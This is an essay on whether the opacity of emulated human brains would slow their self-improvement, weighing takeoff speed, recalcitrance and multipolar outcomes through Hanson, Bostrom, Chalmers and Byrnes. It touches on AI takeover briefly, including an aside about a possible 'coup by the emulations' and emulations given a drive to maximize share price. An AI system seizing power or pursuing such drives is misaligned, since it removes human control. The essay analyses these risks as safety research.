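# Would the opacity of emulated brains slow their self-improvement?

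## Brain emulation and the argument that opacity slows it

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, record its cells and their connections, and simulate them together on a computer. If the model were close enough to the original, it would behave as that person would, with the same memories, habits and skills, and could do the same work. Nobody has made one yet. Some writers call it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". An emulation differs from de novo AI, which people design or train from scratch, and from neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles or parts from the brain without copying any one person.

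Hanson compares brain emulation to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. The program's owner could watch it run, guess how it works, and write a new program to match. Or the owner could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. Whoever writes the emulator has to know the old computer well but can do the job "without understanding how the old software works", as Hanson told the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. In a brain, the cells correspond to the old computer, and a person's knowledge and ways of thinking correspond to the program. Hanson's list of what engineers still lack includes cheap enough computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not a theory of thought.

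Such an emulation would be opaque. Its owners could read the state of every simulated neuron, and run or stop the emulation at will, without knowing how its parts produce a talent for algebra. Old video games played on emulators are similar. Players can run a game at double speed, save it at any moment and open ten copies at once. By searching the game's memory, they may even find and change the number that stores their remaining lives. But to write a good new level, somebody has to work out how the program works.

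### More copies, faster copies, better minds

An economy of emulations could grow in the same three ways: by adding copies, by running them faster, or by improving the minds themselves. Copying alone is enough for very fast growth. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes a world in which a firm trains one emulation for a job and copies it a million times, and the world economy may double every few weeks. Hanson's main reason is that factories could then produce labor as fast as they produce other capital. He bases the figure partly on how long today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass, and partly on history. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) reports his estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years under industry. One more jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks.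 Even at four weeks, output would grow some eight-thousandfold in a year. This growth doesn't require emulations to be any cleverer than the people whose brains the engineers scanned. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson already expected "a sharp transition to an upload-dominated world", driven partly by fast and cheap replication.

An emulation's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He doubts that faster emulations would add much to economic growth, and his cost rule suggests why, since running one worker at 1,000 times human speed would cost as much as running 1,000 workers at human speed. But speed matters a great deal for research that has to be done step by step. Bostrom imagines a leading team of emulations that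 runs at 100,000 times human speed and has a six-month head start on its rivals, which would give it 50,000 subjective years to think.

Making emulations more intelligent is different from making them faster or more numerous. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats an "intelligence explosion" and a "speed explosion" as logically independent, and adds in a footnote a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. He also stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. Opacity directly affects only gains in intelligence in this sense, because copying an emulation or running it on faster chips takes no insight into how it works. Some reductions in the computing power needed would depend on finding simpler models of neurons, but that takes knowledge of the brain's parts, and anyone who had built an emulation would have plenty of it.

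If opacity makes emulations hard to make smarter, it therefore limits the quality of minds. Output, population and the total amount of thinking could all still climb steeply, even if that limit held completely.

### The argument in steps

In short, the argument is that people can copy a brain without understanding it but cannot improve it without understanding it, so emulations will stay near human level for a long time. The full version needs five premises, and each could be refuted by a specific finding.

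1. Engineers can copy a human brain part by part, and the copy will behave as the original did. This fails if thought depends on molecular detail too fine to scan or too costly to run, and then there are no emulations to argue about.
2. Copying takes knowledge of the parts but no account of how thought arises from them. This fails if builders cannot get a model to work until they have learned what the main circuits do. The first emulation would then arrive already half understood.
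3. Making a copied mind much smarter than any human does take such an account. This fails if trial-and-error search (changing copies, testing them and keeping the better ones) yields large gains, or if adding simulated neurons and training the result does.
4. The account will be a long time coming, even with emulations at work on it. This fails if emulations that experiment on copies of their own brains, at high speed, work it out in a few calendar years.
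5. Nothing else reaches far beyond human level in the meantime. This fails if de novo AI gets there first, or if emulations build it.

The first four premises together imply that emulations stay near human level for a long time. With the fifth, they imply a slow takeoff, meaning a slow transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability.

Bostrom comes close to stating the second premise. He writes that emulation relies on "wholesale copying of biology", which may not require a comprehensive understanding of cognition at the level of whole systems but would certainly require a great deal of understanding at the level of components. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing on Edge, gave a version of the third premise. He expected simulated animal nervous systems to speed up neurobiology greatly, but listed among their drawbacks that we would understand the designs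 poorly and so have little ability to modify them. He supported this with a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who analyzed small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, that it is usually easier to compose a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to describe how an existing circuit does so.

Hanson gives the best-known statement of the third premise. He writes that because complex brains remain poorly understood, nobody can usefully reorganize an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks". A tweak changes a setting, such as the rate of learning at the synapses (the junctions between neurons), without any redesign. Elsewhere he has likened what evolution gave humans to "spaghetti code", but in the outline of the book he assumes the limit on tweaks, giving only our poor understanding of brains as a reason, and asks what the economy would look like if it held. The limited set may still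 be large, since his account of wages supposes that a thousand useful tweaks are available by the time emulations have driven pay down to near the cost of their hardware. A thousand small improvements might add up to a lot or very little, depending on whether their effects accumulate.

Hanson also assumed something close to the fifth premise. He judged from the pace of AI research up to 2016 that de novo AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. That now looks wrong, because AI systems trained from scratch do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. The full argument is therefore doubtful as a forecast of how machine intelligence will first reach and pass the human level, whether or not opacity slows emulations. The narrower claim that emulations would themselves be hard to raise above human level is unaffected, because it rests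 on the first four premises.

### Chalmers on extendible methods

The argument that opacity slows self-improvement may also appear alongside a distinction that Chalmers drew when discussing the step from human-level AI to AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He argued that this step is easy if people reach human level by an extendible method, which he defines as "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, because researchers can go on improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex does not make the babies geniuses, so this method is not obviously extendible.

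Chalmers describes brain emulation as another method that is "not obviously extendible". His reason is that better scanning and modeling only bring a copy closer to the original, and a perfect emulation of an average person is an average person. That would be true even if neuroscientists understood the brain completely. His argument therefore supports the claim that emulation does not lead above human level by itself, but not the claim that opacity would stop people from modifying an emulation. He allows that people "might" be able to modify emulated brains in significant ways to increase their intelligence. He also suggests that emulations on fast hardware or in large clusters could produce AI+ much sooner than humans would, and that brain simulations could teach researchers how cognition works.

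Chalmers thinks AI+ would follow soon after human-level AI whether or not the method that produced the human-level AI is extendible, because a non-extendible method would probably be of great help in finding an extendible one. This counts against the claim that opacity would slow self-improvement. But by "soon" he means within decades, a deliberately cautious figure. A gap of several decades between the first emulation and the first mind clearly above human level would be consistent with his conclusion, and also with what most people who expect opacity to slow self-improvement have in mind.

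### Opacity as recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff helps to show what the brake has to achieve. Bostrom writes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the inverse of how readily the system responds to that effort. He calls the expression merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its three quantities. Even so, the opacity argument clearly concerns the denominator. It claims that an emulation at around human level has high recalcitrance because nobody knows what to change.

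Bostrom guesses that recalcitrance would fall once the first emulation exists. Making the first one requires formidable scanning and image-processing technology, perhaps hundreds of machines on an industrial scale. Enhancing an existing one, he writes, is "essentially a software problem", and could be much easier. Programmers might, for example, add neurons to different areas of the cortex and see how performance changes. Many of the other improvements he lists have little to do with better minds. More efficient code makes emulations cheaper or faster. New ways of managing workers who can be copied and reset make an organization more productive. Scanning more brains adds people with other talents, each still within the human range. Only the cortex experiments and the search for better variants of the algorithms bear on whether opacity slows emulations' self-improvement, and he suggests these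 might work but gives no evidence that they would. He expects recalcitrance to rise again once the easy gains have been made.

He adds that a more fundamental reorganization of an emulation's architecture might be possible, but that this "takes us off the emulation path and into AI territory". If "emulation" is used that way, the claim that emulations stay near human level is partly true by definition, because a mind that engineers had redesigned enough to make it superhuman would no longer count as an emulation. To judge how much opacity would slow self-improvement, we need to know how hard that redesign would be, whether or not the result is called an emulation.

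The numerator, the effort put into improvement, matters as much as recalcitrance. Extra copies and higher speeds add to the effort available for making minds smarter, even though they make no single mind smarter. If opacity made an emulation a hundred times harder to improve, and copying and speed multiplied useful research effort by a hundred, the rate of improvement would be unchanged. Useful effort seldom grows in proportion to copies and speed, because teams repeat one another's work and some experiments take a fixed time. But anyone who argues that opacity would slow self-improvement still has to show that recalcitrance is high relative to the effort emulation would make available, not just that today's scientists find brains hard to understand.

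### Why the length of the takeoff matters

Writers on AI safety care whether opacity slows self-improvement because a slow takeoff would leave more time to respond. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. During a slow takeoff, governments could try different policies in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties and build new security systems, whereas the outcome of a fast one would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations.

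In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether anyone should promote emulation as a safer route than AI. He lists three "putative" advantages: better-understood performance, human motives and a slower takeoff. He writes that "it is not clear why" emulation should give a slower takeoff, and suggests only two possible reasons. Emulation uses computing power less efficiently than AI can, so there might be less spare hardware for the first emulations to spread into. An AI might also absorb all the available computing power into one giant intellect, while emulations would forgo superior quality of mind and pull ahead of humanity only in speed and numbers. The first reason has nothing to do with opacity, and the second assumes that emulations would not improve the quality of their minds, which is what the opacity argument is supposed to show. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group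 guide to the chapter, suggests that an emulation transition might even be the faster of the two, since there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

The chapter treats opacity as a hazard. Bostrom points out that we could know what a digitized human mind can do today without knowing how it will respond to changes meant to enhance it, and that a carefully designed AI might be more predictable in this respect. If so, not knowing how emulations will respond makes improving them more dangerous as well as slower.

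A takeoff that is slow for emulations could still be fast for humans, whose treaties and elections run on calendar time. At 1,000 times human speed, a problem that took emulated scientists a thousand years of research would delay progress by one calendar year. Although Hanson assumes only limited tweaks to emulated minds, he suggests the em era would last only a year or two. If superintelligence followed directly, that would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Bostrom also warns that people who survived the arrival of emulations would face a second transition, to AI, because AI could still be built and would be the more powerful technology once mature. Fast and numerous emulations might help them through it.

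A takeoff that was slow in calendar time would still have a drawback, because it would make what Bostrom calls a multipolar outcome more likely. In that outcome, many powers compete and none has overall control. A project with a six-month lead may keep it through a takeoff that lasts a week, but a takeoff that lasts thirty years gives its rivals time to catch up. Bostrom thinks it "very doubtful" that a multipolar world is desirable. He argues that if a world of powers that nobody can bind to an agreement is likely to end in catastrophe, it might be worth accepting more risk during a faster takeoff to have a single power in charge afterwards.

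## How much the builders of an emulation would already understand

The second premise is that people can copy a brain without understanding it. To test this, we have to look at the two jobs that copying involves. Scanning establishes which neurons are connected and how strongly. Functional modeling establishes how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and changes with experience.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its central distinction from the field's usual starting point, the roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out,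 it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

That definition doesn't require understanding, but the builder has to choose the level of detail, and choosing well depends on knowing which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's unresolved questions, including whether an emulation needs to model glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), particular proteins or chemical signals.

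### Scanning and functional modeling

To scan a brain at the level of synapses, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This work requires chemistry, optics and image processing, but hardly any theory of the mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

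But electron microscopes show shapes and reveal little about the molecules that set a synapse's strength or a neuron's excitability. Expansion microscopy helps by swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, while preserving labels attached to particular proteins. The team still has to choose which proteins to label, and because scanning destroys the brain, it can't go back for any it missed.

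Functional modeling starts with equations for each neuron. In the simplest, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while detailed ones track separate ion channels in different parts of the cell. The modeler then needs numbers to put into the equations, ideally from recordings of the same brain while it was alive. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out each cell and each spike. In mammals, light scatters in the tissue, so individual cells more than a millimeter or so deep can't be seen. The builders of a mouse or human emulation will therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their shapes and molecules, using rules worked out in smaller animals. Such rules would be general knowledge about neurons, which the premise allows.

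### Where the work stands

These are Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for five animals, as of 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole animal, several times | about 150 | crawl toward a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | over 70,000, about once a second | hold position in a current; predict activity in one eye-movement circuit |
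| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain; whole central nervous system of a male | tens of thousands | predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million, twice a second | reproduce some activity of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain | about 100 from one probe | show that computers can run networks of this size |

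The best support for the second premise comes from research on the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from the connectome. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and used its predicted chemical transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbors. The only number they had left to set was the overall strength of a synapse. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. It also predicted that a certain class of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which nobody had known.

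That is a lot to get from a wiring diagram and very crude neurons. But biologists had already studied the feeding and grooming circuits closely, and Shiu's team used that knowledge to set the model's one free parameter. They tuned it until stimulating the fly's sugar sensors drove the motor neuron for a particular feeding muscle to about 80 percent of its maximum. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the circuits people use for algebra. The model's neurons were also silent until stimulated, and it left out gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and most effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

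Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems connected a replica of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories. In September, the release of the male fly's connectome set off a run of viral videos in which fly brains appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

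Work on the human brain is much less advanced. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model fitted to recordings would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense, unless its inner workings also matched the brain's.

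### Why the worm still has no faithful emulation

Biologists published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986. Four decades later, no model reproduces all of the worm's behavior, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

Much of the trouble is that the wiring diagram leaves out most of what a modeler needs. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the volunteers of OpenWorm, which began in 2011, had to borrow values from other species. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head, measured how other neurons responded across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often took routes the anatomy did not predict. Neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells. The worm has more than 300 chemicals of one such class, the neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues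 found no simulation that included them.

Wiring also differs between individual worms. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections may vary between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 diagram combined sections from five animals. A model that takes its wiring from some worms and its activity from others therefore doesn't describe any individual worm. Many different settings of a model can also produce the same activity, so experimenters can't identify the right ones just by watching an undisturbed animal. They have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

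Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Errors shrank with more data. If that trend continued, predicting 180 time steps instead of 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Nearly every item on this list is a gap in knowledge about parts, and nobody is held up by the lack of a theory of worm cognition. The worm's history is therefore weaker evidence against the second premise than it first appears. It is weaker still because fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no well-funded institute has taken on emulating the worm. The history does show that "knowledge of the parts" covers a lot.

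### Update rules

The largest gap in that knowledge is in the update rules, which govern how neurons and their connections change with experience. Engineers usually stop changing an artificial network's connections once it is trained, but a brain keeps changing as it runs. Some changes at a synapse fade within a second, others last for hours, and over days neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

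A scan can't show any of this, because it captures dead tissue at a single moment, and nobody can scan the same synapse in that detail twice. Recordings from living animals follow activity over time, but in every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the longest recording covered at most a hundredth of the lifespan. Experimenters can study single neurons in a dish for longer, but a rule that holds there may fail in a working brain, where hormones, sleep and stress all affect learning.

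Many models therefore keep the connections fixed. A human emulation with fixed connections might act convincingly for seconds or minutes, using the activity already in the network, and might finish a sentence or catch a ball. But it could not learn a colleague's name, or remember in the afternoon what it had tried in the morning. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter web version of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation. They include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and several cell types, but not the ability to learn.

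An emulation that cannot learn cannot do research, so it cannot help to improve itself. The opacity argument is about emulations that work for years of subjective time, so their builders must have found update rules that stay accurate for that long. Those rules describe how the brain learns. Knowing them would still leave a great deal unexplained. Engineers know exactly how training changes each connection in an artificial network, but they can't explain most of what the trained network does. An emulation's builders could likewise have a good understanding of how the brain learns while knowing very little of what a particular brain has learned.

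### Byrnes's case against copying without understanding

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that good models of cells are enough to emulate a brain, because a brain's signal processing is just the sum of what its cells do. Since the brain evolved to process signals reliably, he argues, the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the far more numerous ones that do not. Artificial ears and eyes already work because of this isolation. He expects that within a millennium at most, scientists will know how each type of cell transforms signals and can then emulate all the cells together.

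The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts that a brain can be emulated without first working out how it functions. He attributes the opposite view to Hanson and to a researcher known as davidad, though he says he may have misread them. He contrasts two imaginary programs. The first, which Hanson's method would produce, lists line after line of details such as the properties of neuron 782384364 and the type of synapse that joins it to neuron 935783951. The second resembles an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with readable algorithms and variables called things like "value function". Only the contents of its trained models, which hold one person's memories and beliefs, are illegible. Byrnes thinks that if anyone ever builds an emulation, it will be of the second kind.

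Five of his examples suggest that the parts are stranger and slower than Hanson's picture allows.

- **Taste aversion.** An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid it. In the insular cortex, a new taste sets off molecular processes that start within about half an hour and wind down after three and eight hours. A scientist who assumed that neurons depend only on the last few seconds would find the data senseless.
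- **Odd synapses.** In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites, the branches that normally receive them.
- **Storage in the nucleus.** Neurons may keep some lasting information in their patterns of gene expression. Byrnes doubts that this is the main way people learn, but he also doubts that a modeler could ignore it.
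- **Glial clocks.** In the brain's timekeeping center, glial cells called astrocytes switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm and influence when an animal is active.
- **Slow receptors.** Many receptors act by starting a chain of reactions inside the cell, which can change almost anything about it over almost any period, including its update rules.

Hanson's method looks attractive if the brain builds a huge variety of circuits from a few kinds of component. Byrnes suspects that there are about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. He estimates that there are at most hundreds or low thousands of kinds of circuit, because some 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. The same limit presumably applies to the kinds of component. If so, the catalog is long but finite, and Hanson could accept all five examples, since his timeline has a millennium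 to spare. The examples make the parts harder to learn, but they don't show that anyone needs to know more than the parts.

The other three examples are about assembly, and they are stronger objections. During suckling, the brain cells that release the hormone oxytocin fire together every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew exactly what they wanted to explain and could reach the cells unusually easily, yet they needed decades to build a model from individual neurons that reproduced the pulses. The cells turned out to be signaling through their dendrites and through chemicals that spread between them. Byrnes also quotes a book, whose account he had not checked, as saying that researchers still could not fully explain how a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's gut functions, after decades of work with a complete wiring diagram. His third example is the worm,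 whose details he says he knows less well.

In all three, researchers knew what the circuit should do and could tell when a model had failed. A team copying a brain without understanding it would often lack that check. Byrnes writes that until the simulation behaves properly, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". If the builders know what a circuit is for, they can judge whether leaving out gene expression matters there, and perhaps find a substitute that takes less computation.

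Builders can notice that an emulation's simulated neurons fire twice as often as the real ones did without knowing what the circuit is for. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find errors in this way, by comparing a model first with recordings that its makers had set aside for testing, and then with the animal's behavior. This could work well in flies and fish. In people the recordings will be sparse, so builders would have to apply what they had learned from other animals. For abilities that other animals lack, such as mathematics, they might have little to check except the emulation's answers, and from a wrong answer they could tell that something was broken but not where.

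One reply to Byrnes's post, by a member of a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" that included the writer Gwern, proposes a way to avoid the problem. The group would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors and train an artificial network to control a digital mouse exactly as the real one moves. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The commenter writes "No neuroscience required, strictly speaking", though it would help. Eric Wang and colleagues have already done something similar on a smaller scale. They trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos. If the method ever reproduced a whole person, the result would be at least as opaque as Hanson's. It would also be closer to the diary model than to an emulation, and might fail in situations unlike any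 in its training data.

### What failed attempts would teach

The first working emulation will probably follow a long series of broken ones, and its builders would learn a good deal from repairing them, because each repair shows that some feature matters for some ability. Models of small animals already give such results. When Zhao and colleagues removed connections from a simulated worm, it had trouble moving forward. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect motion and found that its success depended heavily on which synapses excite and which inhibit.

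By the time an emulation worked, its builders would have a long record of what breaks a mind. They would need to know more than that to improve one, just as a mechanic who knows that an engine stops without its fuel pump may not know how to double its power. But the record would narrow the search for improvements and make the first emulation less opaque than the argument assumes.

Byrnes thinks the builders would know far more than that and could change the emulation deliberately. They might train a new one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace its innate drives with a drive to maximize a company's share price. He regards this as extraordinarily dangerous and says he wishes the opaque version were possible, since random changes to it would mostly break it. He therefore agrees that a truly opaque emulation would be hard to improve, but he doesn't expect anyone to build one.

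### Partial knowledge and neuromorphic AI

If builders have to learn how the brain works before they can copy one, they or others may use that knowledge before any brain is copied. An AI developer who learned the cortex's update rules could build a network that learns by those rules and train it from scratch, without any particular person's connectome. The result would be neuromorphic AI. Bostrom raised this possibility in *Superintelligence* as a reason for caution about promoting emulation, because a push toward emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first, and he thought this might be an especially unsafe kind of machine intelligence.

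Some people who worry about AI go further and argue that emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely. The parts of an emulation differ greatly in difficulty, they reason, so researchers will master some of them years before the rest. A capable AI needs only the parts that make it effective, so it could be built before a trustworthy emulation, which needs nearly everything that makes a person humane. AI companies have the money and staff to exploit whatever appears first, and a project large enough to emulate a human brain could hardly keep its findings secret for long. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make matters worse, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to be human. On this view, a serious but unfinished project would most likely produce a more powerful AI and no emulation.

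How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Scanning alone produces a map, not a learning rule, and Byrnes wants a human connectome whichever side is right about the next step. He also considers scanning the slow and expensive part. The danger comes mostly from work on learning rules, which a useful emulation also requires. Neuroscience has so far given AI developers little of this work, perhaps because so little of it exists. De novo AI has advanced a long way without it, and the further it advances, the less a learning rule borrowed from the brain would add.

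Even if an emulation came first, the knowledge used to build it would also help people build other kinds of AI. Byrnes expects that, once somebody had built an emulation by reverse engineering, others would build brain-like AI that didn't copy any particular person within a couple of years at most, barring something strange such as a coup by the emulations. After that, difficulty in improving emulations would no longer hold back machine intelligence as a whole.

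## Why a brain is hard to change, and how hard

The owner of a working emulation could change any number in it to strengthen a single synapse, silence a region or double the rate of learning everywhere, then undo the change a moment later. Surgeons and drug designers have far less freedom. Whether this freedom would help anyone make a smarter mind depends on how the parts of a brain rely on one another and on how much room for improvement natural selection has left.

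### Tangled code

Programmers can often edit every part of a system and still struggle to improve the whole. Hanson draws on their experience in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that treats the structures in a brain as a kind of code and compares them with the code people write. He borrows the ideas of modularity and abstraction from software design. A system is modular if its parts depend on one another as little as possible, so that a change to one forces few changes elsewhere. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces of code with a few general ones. For example, a program that calculates sales tax in forty places is easier to update if all forty use the same routine.

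Hanson thinks brains are highly abstracted but not very modular, and he explains this by a shortage of space. A programmer can add a feature by writing new code, because memory is plentiful. But neurons take up room in the skull and use a lot of energy, so brains could evolve a new ability only by adding neurons, losing an old ability, or doing what they already did more compactly. He argues that over a very long time, this pressure produced code that is better organized than anything people write, but in which nearly everything connects to everything else.

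Dense connections make changes risky. Suppose someone improves one circuit, and each circuit that relies on its old behavior independently has a 95 percent chance of still working after the change. If ten circuits rely on it, the chance that they all still work is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If a hundred do, it is about 0.6 percent. Real circuits can also work partially, so the true odds are better than this, but they still get worse with every extra dependency.

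Brains also lack some of the separations that programmers rely on, such as those between hardware and software, learning and doing, and memory and processing. A laptop's owner can replace its processor and keep the files. In a brain, the synapses that store knowledge also do much of the processing. Someone who made an emulation's synapses change twice as fast to speed up learning might find that new experiences also overwrote old knowledge twice as fast. Emulation separates the simulated brain from the computer that runs it, but memory and processing are as hard to separate in the simulation as in the original brain.

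The brain also lacks the variable names and comments that programmers use to explain what each part of their code is for. Natural selection kept whatever worked, so there is no plan for biologists to recover. The people building emulations would produce some notes as they made repairs, mostly about what breaks.

These obstacles apply to editing, which is not the only way to improve a system. Engineers improve artificial neural networks, which are also tangled and undocumented, by training them further.

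### Software rot

Hanson has long favored the hypothesis that systems which adapt to their circumstances "tend to get more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts". He calls this rot when it happens in software. Each patch fits the program to current needs but adds dependencies, until writing a new program takes less work than patching the old one again.

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who thought the software behind the internet was a counterexample. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel to run Unix on 386 PCs. It now runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android's kernel, and Lemire judged that it had become thousands of times more flexible. Hanson distinguishes a system's content, which people can easily change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. He thinks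 Linux could grow old and large because its core architecture stayed the same. He argues that an architecture gets harder to change as it carries more content.

Learning a language or taking a chemistry course changes an emulation's content, but changing how its cortex stores memories would alter the architecture on which a lifetime of content depends. Lemire's Linux example still shows that a system can improve enormously while keeping its original architecture. But Linux programmers can read its source code, and there is no such code for an emulation's owner to read.

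Hanson thinks people grow less flexible with age because what they have learned rots, but he sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved systems that do the learning. If he is right, owners could avoid much of the problem by retraining a younger copy of an emulation. That would keep the emulation flexible but wouldn't make it any smarter than it was when young.

He is also unconvinced that these difficulties would put emulations at a disadvantage. Many people expect human-like software to lose to other kinds because it is harder to understand and modify, but he argues in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that the software people write today has the same faults. This is a reasonable point about competition between emulations and conventional programs, but sharing these faults doesn't make either easier to improve.

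### The exchange between Hanson and Smigrodzki

In March 2016, Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki began arguing about this on the extropy-chat mailing list, starting from an article by Horgan that was skeptical about uploading. Smigrodzki had spent several years searching unsuccessfully for genes that help wire one part of the brain. Hanson wrote that even 100 megabytes of code can be very complex, and that if it is tangled and undocumented, it could take a very long time to figure out.

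Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed about the midbrain and the structures below it, which he described as spaghetti-like, with genetically determined details. But he thought the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain, were highly modular and probably ran one fairly uniform algorithm. In that case, most of the complexity in an adult's cortex comes from learning. He compared the cortex to AlphaGo, the Go-playing AI, whose basic algorithm he expected to be many times shorter than a description of the system after millions of games.

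Hanson answered that even if the simple parts fill most of the brain, the rest could take a long time to replace with anything that works as well. Smigrodzki accepted this but doubted that it mattered for intelligence, because he thought the difficult parts mostly run the body. He guessed that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might take as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic code. He was also optimistic about experiments on simulated circuits because they would be faster and easier to run. Altering a mouse, reading out the effects and starting the next round takes from six months to a couple of years and needs a university laboratory, whereas a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes.

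They returned to the subject in June, after the publication of *The Age of Em*, to discuss whether anyone could make a "generic" brain, free of one person's accumulated habits and memories. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs, all written as spaghetti code and surviving only as object code, the machine instructions without the readable source. Building one clean financial system from these examples would be very hard, and Hanson thought that building a generic mind from scanned brains would be hard for the same reason.

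Smigrodzki rejected the comparison for several reasons. Old programs come in many languages and structures, while human brains differ only slightly from one another. Programs have a few comments from their authors, but brains have whole scientific disciplines that describe them. Above all, programmers specified the financial code in detail, while a brain organizes itself by applying a few principles to the data it receives. Anyone who knew those principles could build a generic mind without deciphering any particular adult's brain.

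Hanson replied that some old software also learns, usually with statistics, and that a pile of old statistical programs would pose the same problem. He told Smigrodzki that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software, whether a few principles are enough without "masses of other implementation details", or whether all parts of the brain use the same "language". Smigrodzki's best evidence was the brain–machine interface. With a few hundred electrodes and some signal processing, engineers can bypass the cerebellum, the spinal cord and other structures and still move a limb. Hanson called this a single data point and thought the larger conclusion sounded like wishful thinking.

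Neither of them had much evidence, but experiments could settle several of their disagreements. If Smigrodzki is right about uniformity, one set of update rules should work in models of many different areas of cortex with little adjustment. If he is right about modularity, experimenters should be able to replace one area of a simulated animal's brain with the same area from another animal without retuning much else. The interface is a weak test of modularity because it replaces the route from an intention to a movement but doesn't change the circuits that form the intention. Emulations would also let experimenters test rot in people. Old cells and old habits come together in a living person, but an experimenter could give an emulation of an eighty-year-old the cell properties of a twenty-year-old, leave its memories in place, and see whether it learned like a young person.

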